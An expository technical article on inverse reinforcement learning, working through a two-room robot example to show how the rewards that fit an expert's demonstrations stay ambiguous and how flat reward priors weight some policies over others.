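# Bias in reward priors for inverse reinforcement learning: when the prior does not match the policies experts show

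## What do an expert's demonstrations leave undecided?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner instead watches an expert, such as a driver or the operator of a robot arm, and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had in mind both modelling how people and animals learn and supplying a reward function from which a machine can learn to act well.

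Copying the expert's actions would be simpler than recovering the reward, but copied actions may fail when the environment changes. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. People adapt their decision rules to the policy in force, so patterns in their past behaviour are a poor guide to what they will do after a reform. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), give this as a reason for recovering rewards. A learner that knows the expert's reward can make a new plan for the new environment.

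Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, and a learner cannot tell them apart however long it watches the expert in one environment. To act in a new environment, it needs another basis for choosing among them. This is often a reward prior, which is a weighting of reward functions fixed before any demonstration. A prior can look neutral over rewards and still heavily favour some behaviours over others, and this bias matters only because the demonstrations don't determine which reward function to choose.

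### A robot and two rooms

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. In the stay-or-leave example, which is about the smallest one worth studying, a robot moves between two rooms and has two actions to choose from.

- A state s is where things stand: the robot is in room 1 or in room 2.
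- An action a is something the agent can do there: press "stay" or press "leave".
- The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s: pressing "leave" in room 1 puts the robot in room 2 with probability 1.
- The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now counts as 0.81.
- The reward r(s,a) is the number attached to an action in a state: 1 for pressing "stay" in room 2, and 0 for everything else.
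- A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state: "leave" in room 1, "stay" in room 2.
- The value V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards under a policy: room 2 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and room 1 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- The action value Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′), with the sum over next states s′, is the worth of taking action a once and following the policy afterwards: pressing "stay" in room 1 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
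- The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) compares an action with following the policy: "stay" in room 1 has advantage 8.1 − 9 = −0.9, and "leave" in room 2 has advantage 8.1 − 10 = −1.9.

A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state. The robot's policy passes that test.

### From reward to behaviour

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume a model of behaviour, which describes how the expert's behaviour depends on the reward. Three such models are common, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) work with all three in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

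Ng and Russell took the expert to be optimal:

π maximises E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where E is the expectation and t counts the steps. An optimal expert with the rewards above leaves room 1 every time and stays in room 2 every time. That is a lot to ask of human demonstrators, who slip.

Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy model (2010) makes room for variation. Its expert is soft-optimal, which means that it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably:

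π maximises E[ Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ log π(a_t|s_t) ) ].

The positive number λ sets the size of the bonus. The solution gives every action a positive probability, π(a|s) = exp( (Qλ(s,a) − Vλ(s)) / λ ), where Qλ and Vλ are the action value and state value including the bonus.

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir (2007) used a Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its optimal action value:

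π(a|s) is proportional to exp( Q(s,a) / β ).

With β = 1, a Boltzmann expert in the two rooms presses "leave" in room 1 with probability 0.71 and "stay" in room 2 with probability 0.87. This expert values each action as if all its later choices will be perfect, even though it will keep making errors. A soft-optimal expert accounts for its own future randomness when it values an action.

### Every reward that fits

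Suppose the learner has seen enough demonstrations to know the expert's policy exactly, and also knows the transitions. The feasible set contains all the reward functions that explain this policy under the chosen model of behaviour. More demonstrations would not shrink this set.

For an optimal expert the set follows from the definitions in one step. Put the formula for Q into the formula for the advantage and solve for the reward:

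r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + A(s,a).

This identity holds for any reward and any policy. If the expert is optimal, A(s,a) is also zero for the actions the expert takes and zero or negative for the actions it avoids, a condition that goes back to Ng and Russell. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) uses this condition to construct rewards. If we choose any number V(s) for each state and any non-positive number A(s,a) for each avoided action, the identity gives a reward under which the expert is optimal in every state. Every such reward can be constructed this way.

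The advantage term measures how much worse the avoided actions are than the expert's. Demonstrations determine its sign but not its size. Metelli and colleagues note that watching an expert take an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how far the others fall short.

The V terms are harder to see through. They pay the agent V(s) for being in a state and charge it γV(s′) for the state it moves to. Along any path the payments and charges cancel:

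V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + γ²V(s₂) − … = V(s₀).

Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore collects the same extra amount, V(s₀), for any choice of V. Adding the same amount to every policy's total reward cannot change which policy is best, so the expert's behaviour carries no information about V. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999.

Two rewards in the feasible set illustrate this freedom. The destination reward is the one already in use, which rewards staying in room 2. The habit reward comes from setting V to zero in both rooms and keeping the two advantages.

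| | "leave" in room 1 | "stay" in room 1 | "stay" in room 2 | "leave" in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Habit reward | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.9 |

The destination reward favors being in room 2, while the habit reward only penalizes pressing the wrong button, whichever room the agent is in. Agents with either reward behave identically in these two rooms.

The feasible set of an optimal expert also includes useless rewards, such as a constant reward (where V is constant and every advantage is zero), under which every policy is optimal.

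Experts who vary their actions give more away. Taking logarithms in the soft-optimal formula and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + λ log π(a|s),

with V now standing for the value that includes the bonus. For the Boltzmann expert, the best action in each state has advantage zero. Dividing an action's probability by the probability of the best action leaves exp(A(s,a)/β), and therefore

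r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + β log( π(a|s) / max π(·|s) ),

where max π(·|s) is the probability of the expert's most frequent action in s. In room 1 the ratio is 0.29 to 0.71, whose logarithm is −0.9, the advantage that produced those probabilities. If the learner knows λ or β, the frequencies of the expert's mistakes reveal how costly the mistakes are. A constant reward then fits only an expert who picks actions uniformly at random.

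V is still undetermined. Cao and colleagues proved that, in the soft-optimal model, any function V can be the value function for a given policy, and that exactly one reward matches each choice of V. They support this by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries. A policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. In the two-room example, a stochastic expert fixes two of the reward's four degrees of freedom and leaves a two-dimensional set of candidates. A deterministic optimal expert leaves a four-dimensional region.

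### Same behaviour, different advice

This ambiguity would not matter if the learner stayed in the environment where it watched the expert. If the expert is optimal, every feasible reward ranks the expert's policy first or joint first in that environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes the more general point that ambiguity is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome in the task at hand.

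Now let someone cross the wires in room 1, so that "leave" keeps the robot there and "stay" carries it to room 2. (The target environment in Lazzati and Metelli's simulations differs in much the same way: each arrow moves the agent in the opposite direction.) Planning in room 1 with each reward gives:

destination reward: "stay" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, "leave" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1;

habit reward: "stay" is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.9, "leave" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.

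The best action is "stay" under the destination reward and "leave" under the habit reward. If the expert wanted to reach room 2, a robot planning with the habit reward remains in room 1 forever and earns nothing instead of 9. Because the two rewards differ only through V, demonstrations from a soft-optimal or Boltzmann expert would not have helped distinguish them either.

The shaping stops cancelling because the reward has the old transitions built into it. Write p′ for the transitions of the target environment. Then

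V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) = [ V(s) − γ Σ p′(s′|s,a)V(s′) ] + γ Σ [ p′(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a) ] V(s′).

The first bracket cancels along every path in the target environment, as before. The last sum is a new incentive, which is zero for any action whose effects are unchanged and large where an action now leads to states with very different V. In room 1 it adds 0.9 to "stay" and subtracts 0.9 from "leave", which reverses the ranking of the two buttons.

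The unknown size of the advantages can cause the same problem. If V stays at 9 and 10 but the advantage of "stay" in room 1 is some other non-positive number A, the reward for that button becomes 0.9 + A. In the rewired room, pressing it is worth 9.9 + A, compared with 0 for pressing "leave" for ever, so the robot should press "stay" only if A is above −9.9. An optimal expert's demonstrations fit A = −0.9 and A = −20 equally well. A Boltzmann expert's demonstrations would distinguish these values, at least in principle. With β = 1 and A = −20, the expert would press "stay" about twice in a billion visits.

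General theorems support the same conclusion. Skalse and colleagues proved that where the transitions differ, the learned reward can imply any expected reward in the target environment. Their result is stronger than the two-room case because their rewards may also depend on the state the agent lands in, and demonstrations give no information about transitions that never happen. With rewards of the form r(s,a), the error is limited to the terms just worked out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that changing the discount factor is enough to break the guarantee for any model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged. Metelli and colleagues got positive results on transfer by assuming that every reward feasible in the demonstration environment is also feasible in the target environment. They call this assumption unavoidable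 in their setting, but the two-room example violates it.

### Where the expert never goes

So far the expert has shown its choice in both rooms. Suppose instead that it starts in room 2 and stays there because that is optimal. Room 1 is then not a visited state, meaning a state that the expert's policy reaches with positive probability from its starting state.

Early work on the feasible set required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including those it never reaches. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) dropped that requirement, which makes no sense for a learner with only a fixed batch of recordings. Their feasible set contains every reward under which the expert does as well as possible from its starting point. They proved that this definition constrains the expert's choices only in the states it visits.

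The demonstrations still limit the rewards in the unvisited room, because room 1 must not be so attractive that the expert should have gone there. With rewards of 1 for "stay" and 0 for "leave" in room 2, staying is worth 10 and leaving is worth 0.9 × V(1), where V(1) is the highest value the robot can get from room 1. So V(1) can be at most 11.1, which caps the reward for "stay" in room 1 at 1.11 and the reward for "leave" there at 2.11. Any rewards below those caps fit the demonstrations, however negative they are, so the demonstrations don't show whether the expert would have preferred to stay in room 1 or leave it. A learner whose target environment starts in room 1 therefore has no evidence about its first move.

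Soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts eventually try every action, so they miss only states that no policy can reach. Even these states can matter if they are reachable in the target environment.

### From degeneracy to the feasible set

Cao and colleagues trace the ambiguity to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964, before the field had its name, whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control. Ng and Russell described the set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and called its size "degeneracy". They treated it as a defect and tried to remove it by picking the reward that separates the expert's policy most widely from the alternatives. Many later methods used other criteria but also returned a single reward.

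Metelli and colleagues (2021) estimated the feasible set of rewards and left the choice of one for later. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the explicit form to tasks with a fixed number of steps, where V and the advantages may differ from step to step. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, showed that without further assumptions no algorithm can estimate the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large. They proposed grading each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance under it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, described the feasible set with linear constraints and intersected the sets of several imperfect demonstrators.

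This work has not removed the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for soft-optimal experts to continuous states and actions, and finds that the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes in regions the expert never visits. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) start from the same two ambiguities, which demonstrations under sufficiently different transitions can resolve. A learner with demonstrations from only one environment has to choose among the remaining rewards, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no general consensus on how to do so.

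## How is a behaviour chosen when nothing more can be learned about the reward?

A learner with no further evidence still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing rules for choosing its policy into three families, which look at the best, the worst or the average case over the feasible set. All three start from the loss of a policy. Let J(π, r) be the expected discounted total that policy π collects in the target environment, from its starting state, if r is the expert's true reward. The loss is the shortfall from the best possible total:

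L(r, π) = max over π′ of J(π′, r) − J(π, r).

The learner cannot compute this loss, because it knows only that the expert's reward lies somewhere in the feasible set F.

The robot in the rewired room shows how the rules differ. Suppose for now that F contains only the destination reward and the habit reward. The robot starts in room 1, where "stay" now moves it to room 2. Once in room 2, it remains there.

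| What the robot presses in room 1 | Loss if the destination reward is true | Loss if the habit reward is true |
|---|---|---|
| "stay" | 0 | 0.9 |
| "leave" every time | 9 | 0 |
| either button, by a coin toss each time | 0.82 | 0.82 |

### Take any feasible reward

The best-case rule is

choose π to minimise [ min over r in F of L(r, π) ].

In practice this means finding one feasible reward and planning with it. The loss is zero if that reward is the true one, and can be as high as 9 in the table if it isn't.

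The formula does not help in picking the reward, because the best policy for any feasible reward already achieves the minimum of zero. With an optimal expert, it does not narrow down the policies either, because a constant reward is feasible and every policy has zero loss under it. Another criterion is therefore needed. Ng and Russell used the margin between the expert's policy and other policies. Ziebart's 2008 maximum entropy method and many of its successors used whichever reward the optimisation algorithm reached first.

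These methods are mostly from the 2000s and 2010s and were usually meant to imitate an expert in the expert's own environment, where the choice of reward does little harm. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object to using them for anything else, because nothing suggests that an arbitrary feasible reward is close to the true one, and the methods don't estimate the loss if it isn't.

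### Guard against the worst reward

The worst-case rule is

choose π to minimise [ max over r in F ∩ B of L(r, π) ],

where B is a bounded set of rewards. With only the two rewards in the table, the answer is the coin toss. It never loses more than 0.82, while "stay" can lose 0.9 and "leave" can lose 9.

The bound is needed because the full feasible set is unbounded. If an optimal expert's behaviour fits a reward, it also fits that reward multiplied by any positive number, and the loss grows by the same factor. Every policy in the table loses something under at least one of the two rewards, so its worst loss over all their positive multiples is infinite. The policies then all tie, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a three-action environment. With soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts, the loss can still grow without limit through V.

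The choice of bound affects which policy is best. Suppose B also includes a habit reward ten times as large, which an optimal expert's demonstrations fit equally well. Pressing "stay" can then lose 9 instead of 0.9, and the best policy presses it on only one visit in eleven. Lazzati and Metelli describe a version that uses the box of rewards between −1 and +1, and note that nobody knows what bias this box introduces compared with another bounded set. They also consider the rule too cautious in some cases and generally hard to compute. For a fixed policy, the loss is a convex function of the reward, so its maximum can be at any corner of the region, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states.

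Some questions avoid the computational problem, such as how much a person prefers one given policy to another. The difference between two policies' totals is linear in the reward, so we only need its largest value M and smallest value m over the feasible set. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is (M + m)/2, which can be wrong by at most (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli try this on a simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object, where a person called Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate is therefore 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 1.64. The guarantee is valid but weak, because the range includes both positive and negative values and so the feedback does not show which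 policy Alice prefers.

Under the worst-case approach, the best reward to deploy may be one that the learner knows to be false. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the first version of the same paper, makes this its central point. For example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Two rewards are feasible, one under which the driver always goes fast and one under which the driver breaks the limit only when late. The safest guess for the driver's speed on a day when the driver isn't late is 75 km/h, because it is at most 25 km/h out, even though neither feasible reward predicts that speed.

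How much it helps to choose the reward with the smallest worst-case error depends on how the application measures error. If the measure is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as a distance does, the best choice can at most halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary feasible reward. Planning losses do not behave like a distance, and for them the best choice can reduce the worst-case error to zero. In the original two rooms, for example, a learner that picks the constant reward might press anything, while one that picks the destination reward copies the expert and loses nothing under any feasible reward. The safest reward also depends on the application, so a learner with two tasks may need a different reward for each.

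### Minimise the average loss

The average-case rule needs a weight w(r) for each reward, which is the reward prior:

choose π to minimise ∫_F w(r) L(r, π) dr.

This looks harder than the worst-case rule, since it involves an optimal policy for every reward in F. It reduces to ordinary planning with a single reward, because value is linear in reward. Let d_π(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s in the target environment. Then

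J(π, r) = Σ d_π(s,a) r(s,a),

with the sum over all states and actions. The numbers d_π depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward. Putting this into the average loss gives

∫_F w(r) L(r, π) dr = ∫_F w(r) [ max over π′ of J(π′, r) ] dr − Σ d_π(s,a) ∫_F w(r) r(s,a) dr.

The first term is the same for every π. The second is the total that π would collect under the mean reward

r̄ = ∫_F w(r) r dr / ∫_F w(r) dr,

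multiplied by the total weight ∫_F w(r) dr, which is positive and does not depend on π. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as maximising J(π, r̄). (Proposition 4.5 in the preprint by Lazzati and Metelli omits the factor r inside the first integral. The formula they give just after it is correct.)

With equal weights on the two rewards in the table, the mean reward in room 1 is −0.45 for "stay" and 0 for "leave", and in room 2 it is 0.5 for "stay" and −0.95 for "leave". Pressing "stay" in room 1 is worth −0.45 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.05, which is the average of 9 and −0.9. Pressing "leave" forever is worth 0, so the robot should press "stay". The same holds for other weights unless the habit reward has more than 10/11 of the weight.

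That threshold is high because the choice of behaviour matters ten times as much under the destination reward as under the habit reward. An average depends on the size of each reward as well as its weight, but an optimal expert's demonstrations contain no information about size. Multiplying the habit reward by ten would lower the threshold to one half.

The reduction goes back to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), where Ramachandran and Amir proved it for rewards attached to states and a learner in the expert's own environment. They ended by asking how well the method would work if the learner's transitions differed from the expert's. The algebra still holds in that case, with d_π computed from the new transitions. The reduction assumes that the learner's only objective is expected total reward and that it gets no new evidence about the reward while acting.

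Within those limits, the same mean reward can be used in every target environment, while the worst-case choice must be recomputed for each. The mean is also always a feasible reward when the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Expected return is linear in the reward, so a policy that is optimal under two rewards is also optimal under any average of them. For soft-optimal and Boltzmann experts, the feasible rewards differ only in a term linear in V, so their averages are feasible too.

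The learner must still compute the mean reward and choose the prior. Ramachandran and Amir estimated the mean by sampling, using a random walk through the space of rewards that updates the optimal policy as it goes. They proved that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest allowed reward is inversely proportional to the number of states. They call this restriction harmless because the learner can rescale the rewards afterwards. But a Boltzmann expert is expected to choose more randomly when rewards are smaller, so the same demonstrations become weaker evidence about the reward, and correcting for this removes the guarantee of fast convergence.

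### Which priors do people use?

In most statistical problems a poor prior does limited damage, because enough data will overwhelm it. That does not happen inside the feasible set. Any two rewards that imply the same Boltzmann policy give every possible set of demonstrations the same probability, so

P(r₁ | demonstrations) / P(r₂ | demonstrations) = P(r₁) / P(r₂)

however many demonstrations the learner sees. The prior alone decides how much each of these rewards counts.

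Ramachandran and Amir proposed a small catalogue of reward priors that later work has drawn on. Each state's reward comes independently from the same distribution. They justify this choice by the principle of maximum entropy, which favours assuming no connections between states when there is no other information. R is the largest allowed reward, and σ sets the spread of the distribution.

- **Uniform:** every value between −R and R is equally likely. They recommend it to a learner who is "completely agnostic".
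- **Gaussian:** the density is proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²). The reason they give is that in many real problems most states have negligible rewards.
- **Laplace:** the density is proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ). The reason is the same, but this distribution has a sharper peak at zero and allows more very large rewards.
- **Beta-type:** the density is proportional to 1/√(r(R − r)) for r between 0 and R, which is highest at the two ends. They intend it for planning problems, where most states have low rewards and a few goal states have high ones.

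The symmetric Beta prior is meant for problems with a few goals, but it does not fit them. It makes each state's reward as likely to fall in the upper half of the range as in the lower half, so in a building with a hundred rooms, about fifty would have rewards in the upper half. A prior for problems with a few goals would need to be an asymmetric Beta distribution that favours low rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior built from knowledge of the task. In simulated adventure games, states that differ in only one fact, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have related rewards. They linked the rewards of these neighbouring states using the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. With this prior, they recovered the rewards more accurately than with the uniform and Gaussian priors.

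In large environments it is common to put the prior on a few feature weights instead of on every reward:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_kφ_k(s,a),

where each φ is a known feature, such as being off the road, and each weight w says how much the expert cares about it. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), used Gaussian priors of this kind for a simulated racing driver. They centred the weight for reaching the goal on 1 and the other four on 0, to represent a learner who knows where the driver is heading but not whether the driver likes speed. This removes much of the ambiguity by assumption, since a reward outside the span of the features gets no weight at all. Gaussian process priors are more flexible: they let the reward depend on the features in a non-linear way while making states with similar features likely to have similar rewards.

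All of these need some knowledge about the task, or at least a guess at its scale. The obvious candidate for a learner with neither is a uniform prior over all real rewards, which Ramachandran and Amir suggest trying if one does not want to set R. Such a prior is improper, meaning that its total weight is not finite. Any positive constant density adds up to infinity over an infinite volume, so no constant makes the total 1.

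Statisticians use improper priors when the data are strong enough to give the posterior a finite total, but demonstrations are never strong enough. Adding the same number to every reward leaves a Boltzmann expert's behaviour unchanged, so the probability of the data is constant along an infinite line of rewards. Under a constant prior, the posterior total is therefore infinite, and there is no mean reward to plan with. Lazzati and Metelli rule out the constant prior for the same reason, since their feasible sets are unbounded.

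A learner who wants a uniform prior must therefore limit it to a bounded region. The usual choice is the flat prior, which is uniform over the box where every reward lies between −1 and +1. Lazzati and Metelli call it the most popular prior in the literature. The size of the box makes no difference when the expert is optimal, because doubling it doubles every reward in the feasible part, and so doubles their mean, which doesn't change the best policy. The shape of the region does matter, and the box gives some policies more weight than others. The learner can instead learn the prior from earlier experts, if there are any.

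### The most probable reward instead of the mean

Choi and Kim argued that the learner should plan with the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, rather than the posterior mean. They objected that the mean includes rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, so it never rules out a reward completely, and enough unlikely rewards can shift the mean to a reward for which the expert's behaviour is no longer optimal.

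One example is a chain of five states. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other takes it straight to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, and the first action is best in every state. The learner sees the best action in all five states, knows that the three middle rewards are zero, and has Gaussian priors centred on the true values of the other two. Planning with the posterior mean still gives the wrong action at the left end. With a uniform prior instead, it also gives the wrong action in the next state. Planning with the most probable reward gives the right policy under both priors.

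Ramachandran and Amir had taken the opposite view, that a posterior with several peaks is better represented by its mean. The two views rest on different standards. If the prior and the model of behaviour are correct, the mean minimises the expected loss, even if it treats some observed actions as slips. Choi and Kim want a reward that agrees with what the expert did. In their chain the expert never slipped, so the Boltzmann model misdescribed its behaviour. Their objection also does not apply to an average over the feasible set alone, because that set is convex and contains no conflicting rewards.

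In Choi and Kim's experiments, planning with the most probable reward usually worked better than planning with the mean reward, though less consistently than they say. In grid worlds of 576 and 1,024 cells, the learner saw ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. When it had the true Gaussian prior, the most probable reward brought it closer to the expert's performance in all four comparisons, with a shortfall of 0.16 against 2.21 where the gap was largest. With a uniform prior, the most probable reward did better in three of the four, but its weight estimates were further from the truth in all four. In the racing task, a driver who liked speed reached the goal in about 20 steps, compared with 25 for the policy from the most probable reward and 33 for the policy from the mean. Some of the difference may arise because Choi and Kim could only approximate the mean by sampling, and they report no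 result for the mean with the largest reward functions. The tests also compare policies in the expert's own environment, so they do not measure how well either estimate transfers to others.

Choi and Kim also showed that five earlier methods, most of them described without reference to a prior, amount to finding the most probable reward under suitable definitions of how well a reward fits the data. Four of the five, including maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, correspond to a uniform prior, and the fifth to a Gaussian.

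The most probable reward is of little use once the learner has learned all it can from the demonstrations. If the expert's policy is known exactly and the prior is flat, every feasible reward inside the box is equally probable, so the estimate is an arbitrary feasible reward. A Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero gives a single most probable reward, but for an optimal expert that reward is zero everywhere and therefore useless.

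## Why does a flat prior over rewards not treat policies equally?

The flat prior gives equal weight to every reward in the box between −1 and +1. We can measure how it weights policies by repeatedly drawing a random reward from the box and recording the policy an optimal expert would follow under it. Over many draws, this estimates the induced policy distribution. If the flat prior weighted policies equally, then in an environment with four deterministic policies, each would appear in a quarter of the draws.

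Lazzati and Metelli proved that a flat prior over rewards can treat policies unequally, using an environment small enough to check by hand. They measure a policy's weight by the volume of rewards in the box for which it is optimal from every state, including states the expert never reaches. Rewards under which two policies tie take up no volume, so the weights of all the deterministic policies add up to the volume of the box.

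### Two rooms with a one-way door

The environment is the stay-or-leave example, except that the robot can no longer leave room 2. Both buttons in room 2 keep the robot where it is, but they may carry different rewards. The rewards for "stay" and "leave" are x and q in room 1, and y and z in room 2.

Once in room 2, an optimal robot presses the button with the higher reward for ever, which is worth max(y, z)/(1 − γ). Staying in room 1 for ever is worth x/(1 − γ), and leaving it is worth q + γ max(y, z)/(1 − γ). After multiplying through by 1 − γ, staying is optimal when

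x ≥ (1 − γ) q + γ max(y, z).

As γ approaches 1, the one-off reward q stops mattering. The robot should then stay in room 1 only if x is the largest of x, y and z. Under the flat prior, the three are independent draws from the same distribution, so all six rankings are equally likely.

| In room 1 | In room 2 | Rankings that make this optimal | Share | Volume, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stay" | "stay" | x > y > z | 1/6 | 8/3 |
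| "stay" | "leave" | x > z > y | 1/6 | 8/3 |
| "leave" | "stay" | y > x > z and y > z > x | 1/3 | 16/3 |
| "leave" | "leave" | z > x > y and z > y > x | 1/3 | 16/3 |

Lazzati and Metelli get the first row by integrating over the box, which has volume 2⁴ = 16. This row is enough for their proof, because 8/3 is not a quarter of 16. The other rows and the formula below for a less patient robot are new calculations rather than published results.

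The imbalance arises because a patient robot can get only one permanent reward in room 1 but can choose the better of two in room 2. The larger of two random numbers is usually greater than a third number. This only doubles a policy's weight here, but the gap can be larger in environments with many more options.

It also takes foresight. For any γ, the right-hand side of the condition lies between −1 and +1, and the chance that x exceeds a number t in that range is (1 − t)/2. The average of q is 0 and the average of max(y, z) is 1/3, so the right-hand side averages γ/3 and

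probability of staying in room 1 = 1/2 − γ/6.

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so staying and leaving are equally likely and each of the four policies has probability 1/4. With γ = 0.9, the probability of staying is 0.35, which gives each "stay" policy 0.175 and each "leave" policy 0.325. Planning ahead therefore turns the flat prior over rewards into an uneven prior over policies.

Choosing a different distribution for the individual rewards would not change the shares for a patient robot. The ranking argument requires only that the rewards are independent, come from the same distribution and never tie. If we draw each action's reward independently from Ramachandran and Amir's Gaussian, Laplace or Beta-type prior, the shares as γ approaches 1 are again 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3.

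### Why some policies have more room

Rewards that make a policy optimal still do so when scaled up or averaged together, so they form a cone with its tip at the zero reward. The policies' cones fill the space of rewards and overlap only at their edges. A wide cone covers more of the box than a narrow one, so a flat prior over the box gives its policy more probability.

The widths depend on the discounted action counts d_π(s,a) that policies can achieve, since these determine their total rewards. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the possible values of d_π form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region whose corners come from deterministic policies. With |S| states and |A| actions, its dimension is at most |S|(|A| − 1), so with two rooms and two buttons it is a polygon. A reward gives a direction, and the best policy is the one whose corner lies farthest in that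 direction.

The patient robot's policies can be plotted on an equilateral triangle whose corners stand for spending all its time collecting x, y or z. A robot that always leaves room 1 spends nearly all its time on y or on z, so the two "leave" policies are at those corners. A robot that stays in room 1 collects x if it started there and y or z if it didn't. If it is equally likely to start in either room, the two "stay" policies are halfway along the edges from x to y and from x to z. Joining the four points gives the triangle with the x corner cut off.

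The two corners at the base, which are the "leave" policies, have angles of 60 degrees, and the two at the top, which are the "stay" policies, have angles of 120 degrees. A corner is the farthest point for every direction between the perpendiculars to its two sides. These directions span 180 degrees minus the corner's own angle, so sharper corners are farthest in more directions. The span is 120 degrees for each "leave" policy and 60 degrees for each "stay" policy, which gives the shares of the full circle in the table, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

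Almost all the bias comes from the widths of the cones, which depend on the transitions and the discount factor and would be the same for any region of rewards. The shape of the box has little effect, even though its corners reach farther from zero than its faces do. Redrawing the polygon for γ = 0.9 with a ball, which treats all directions alike, gives a 0.344 chance of staying in room 1, compared with 0.35 under the box.

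*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the polytope are exactly the deterministic policies, and each corner is by definition the only best point for some reward. A small enough change to that reward leaves the policy best, so every deterministic policy's cone has some volume, and a flat prior over r(s,a) gives the policy a positive weight. This holds only if each action can have its own reward.

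### When rewards belong to rooms

Ramachandran and Amir assigned rewards to states instead of actions. They reasoned that demonstrations usually carry little information about the value of individual actions, and that a reward for each action would risk overfitting. Lazzati and Metelli show that the flat prior is even more biased when rewards are assigned to states.

Their environment is the original pair of rooms, where "leave" works in both directions. The robot gets r₁ for each step in room 1 and r₂ for each step in room 2, whatever it presses. Consider a robot that always presses "leave" and so walks back and forth for ever. Its values are

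V(1) = (r₁ + γr₂)/(1 − γ²) and V(2) = (r₂ + γr₁)/(1 − γ²).

In room 1, leaving is at least as good as staying only if V(2) ≥ V(1). In room 2, leaving is at least as good as staying only if V(1) ≥ V(2). Both conditions hold only when the two values are equal, which requires r₁ = r₂. These pairs form a line across the square of possible rewards, and a line has no area, so the flat prior gives the policy of always leaving a weight of zero.

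The same reasoning covers the remaining three policies, which Lazzati and Metelli leave out. Staying wherever the robot starts is optimal only if the two rooms have equal rewards, so this policy also has zero weight. If r₁ > r₂, the robot should go to room 1 and stay there, and if r₂ > r₁, it should go to room 2 and stay there. Each of these two policies has weight 1/2. These weights hold for every γ above zero and any prior that draws the two rewards independently from the same continuous distribution.

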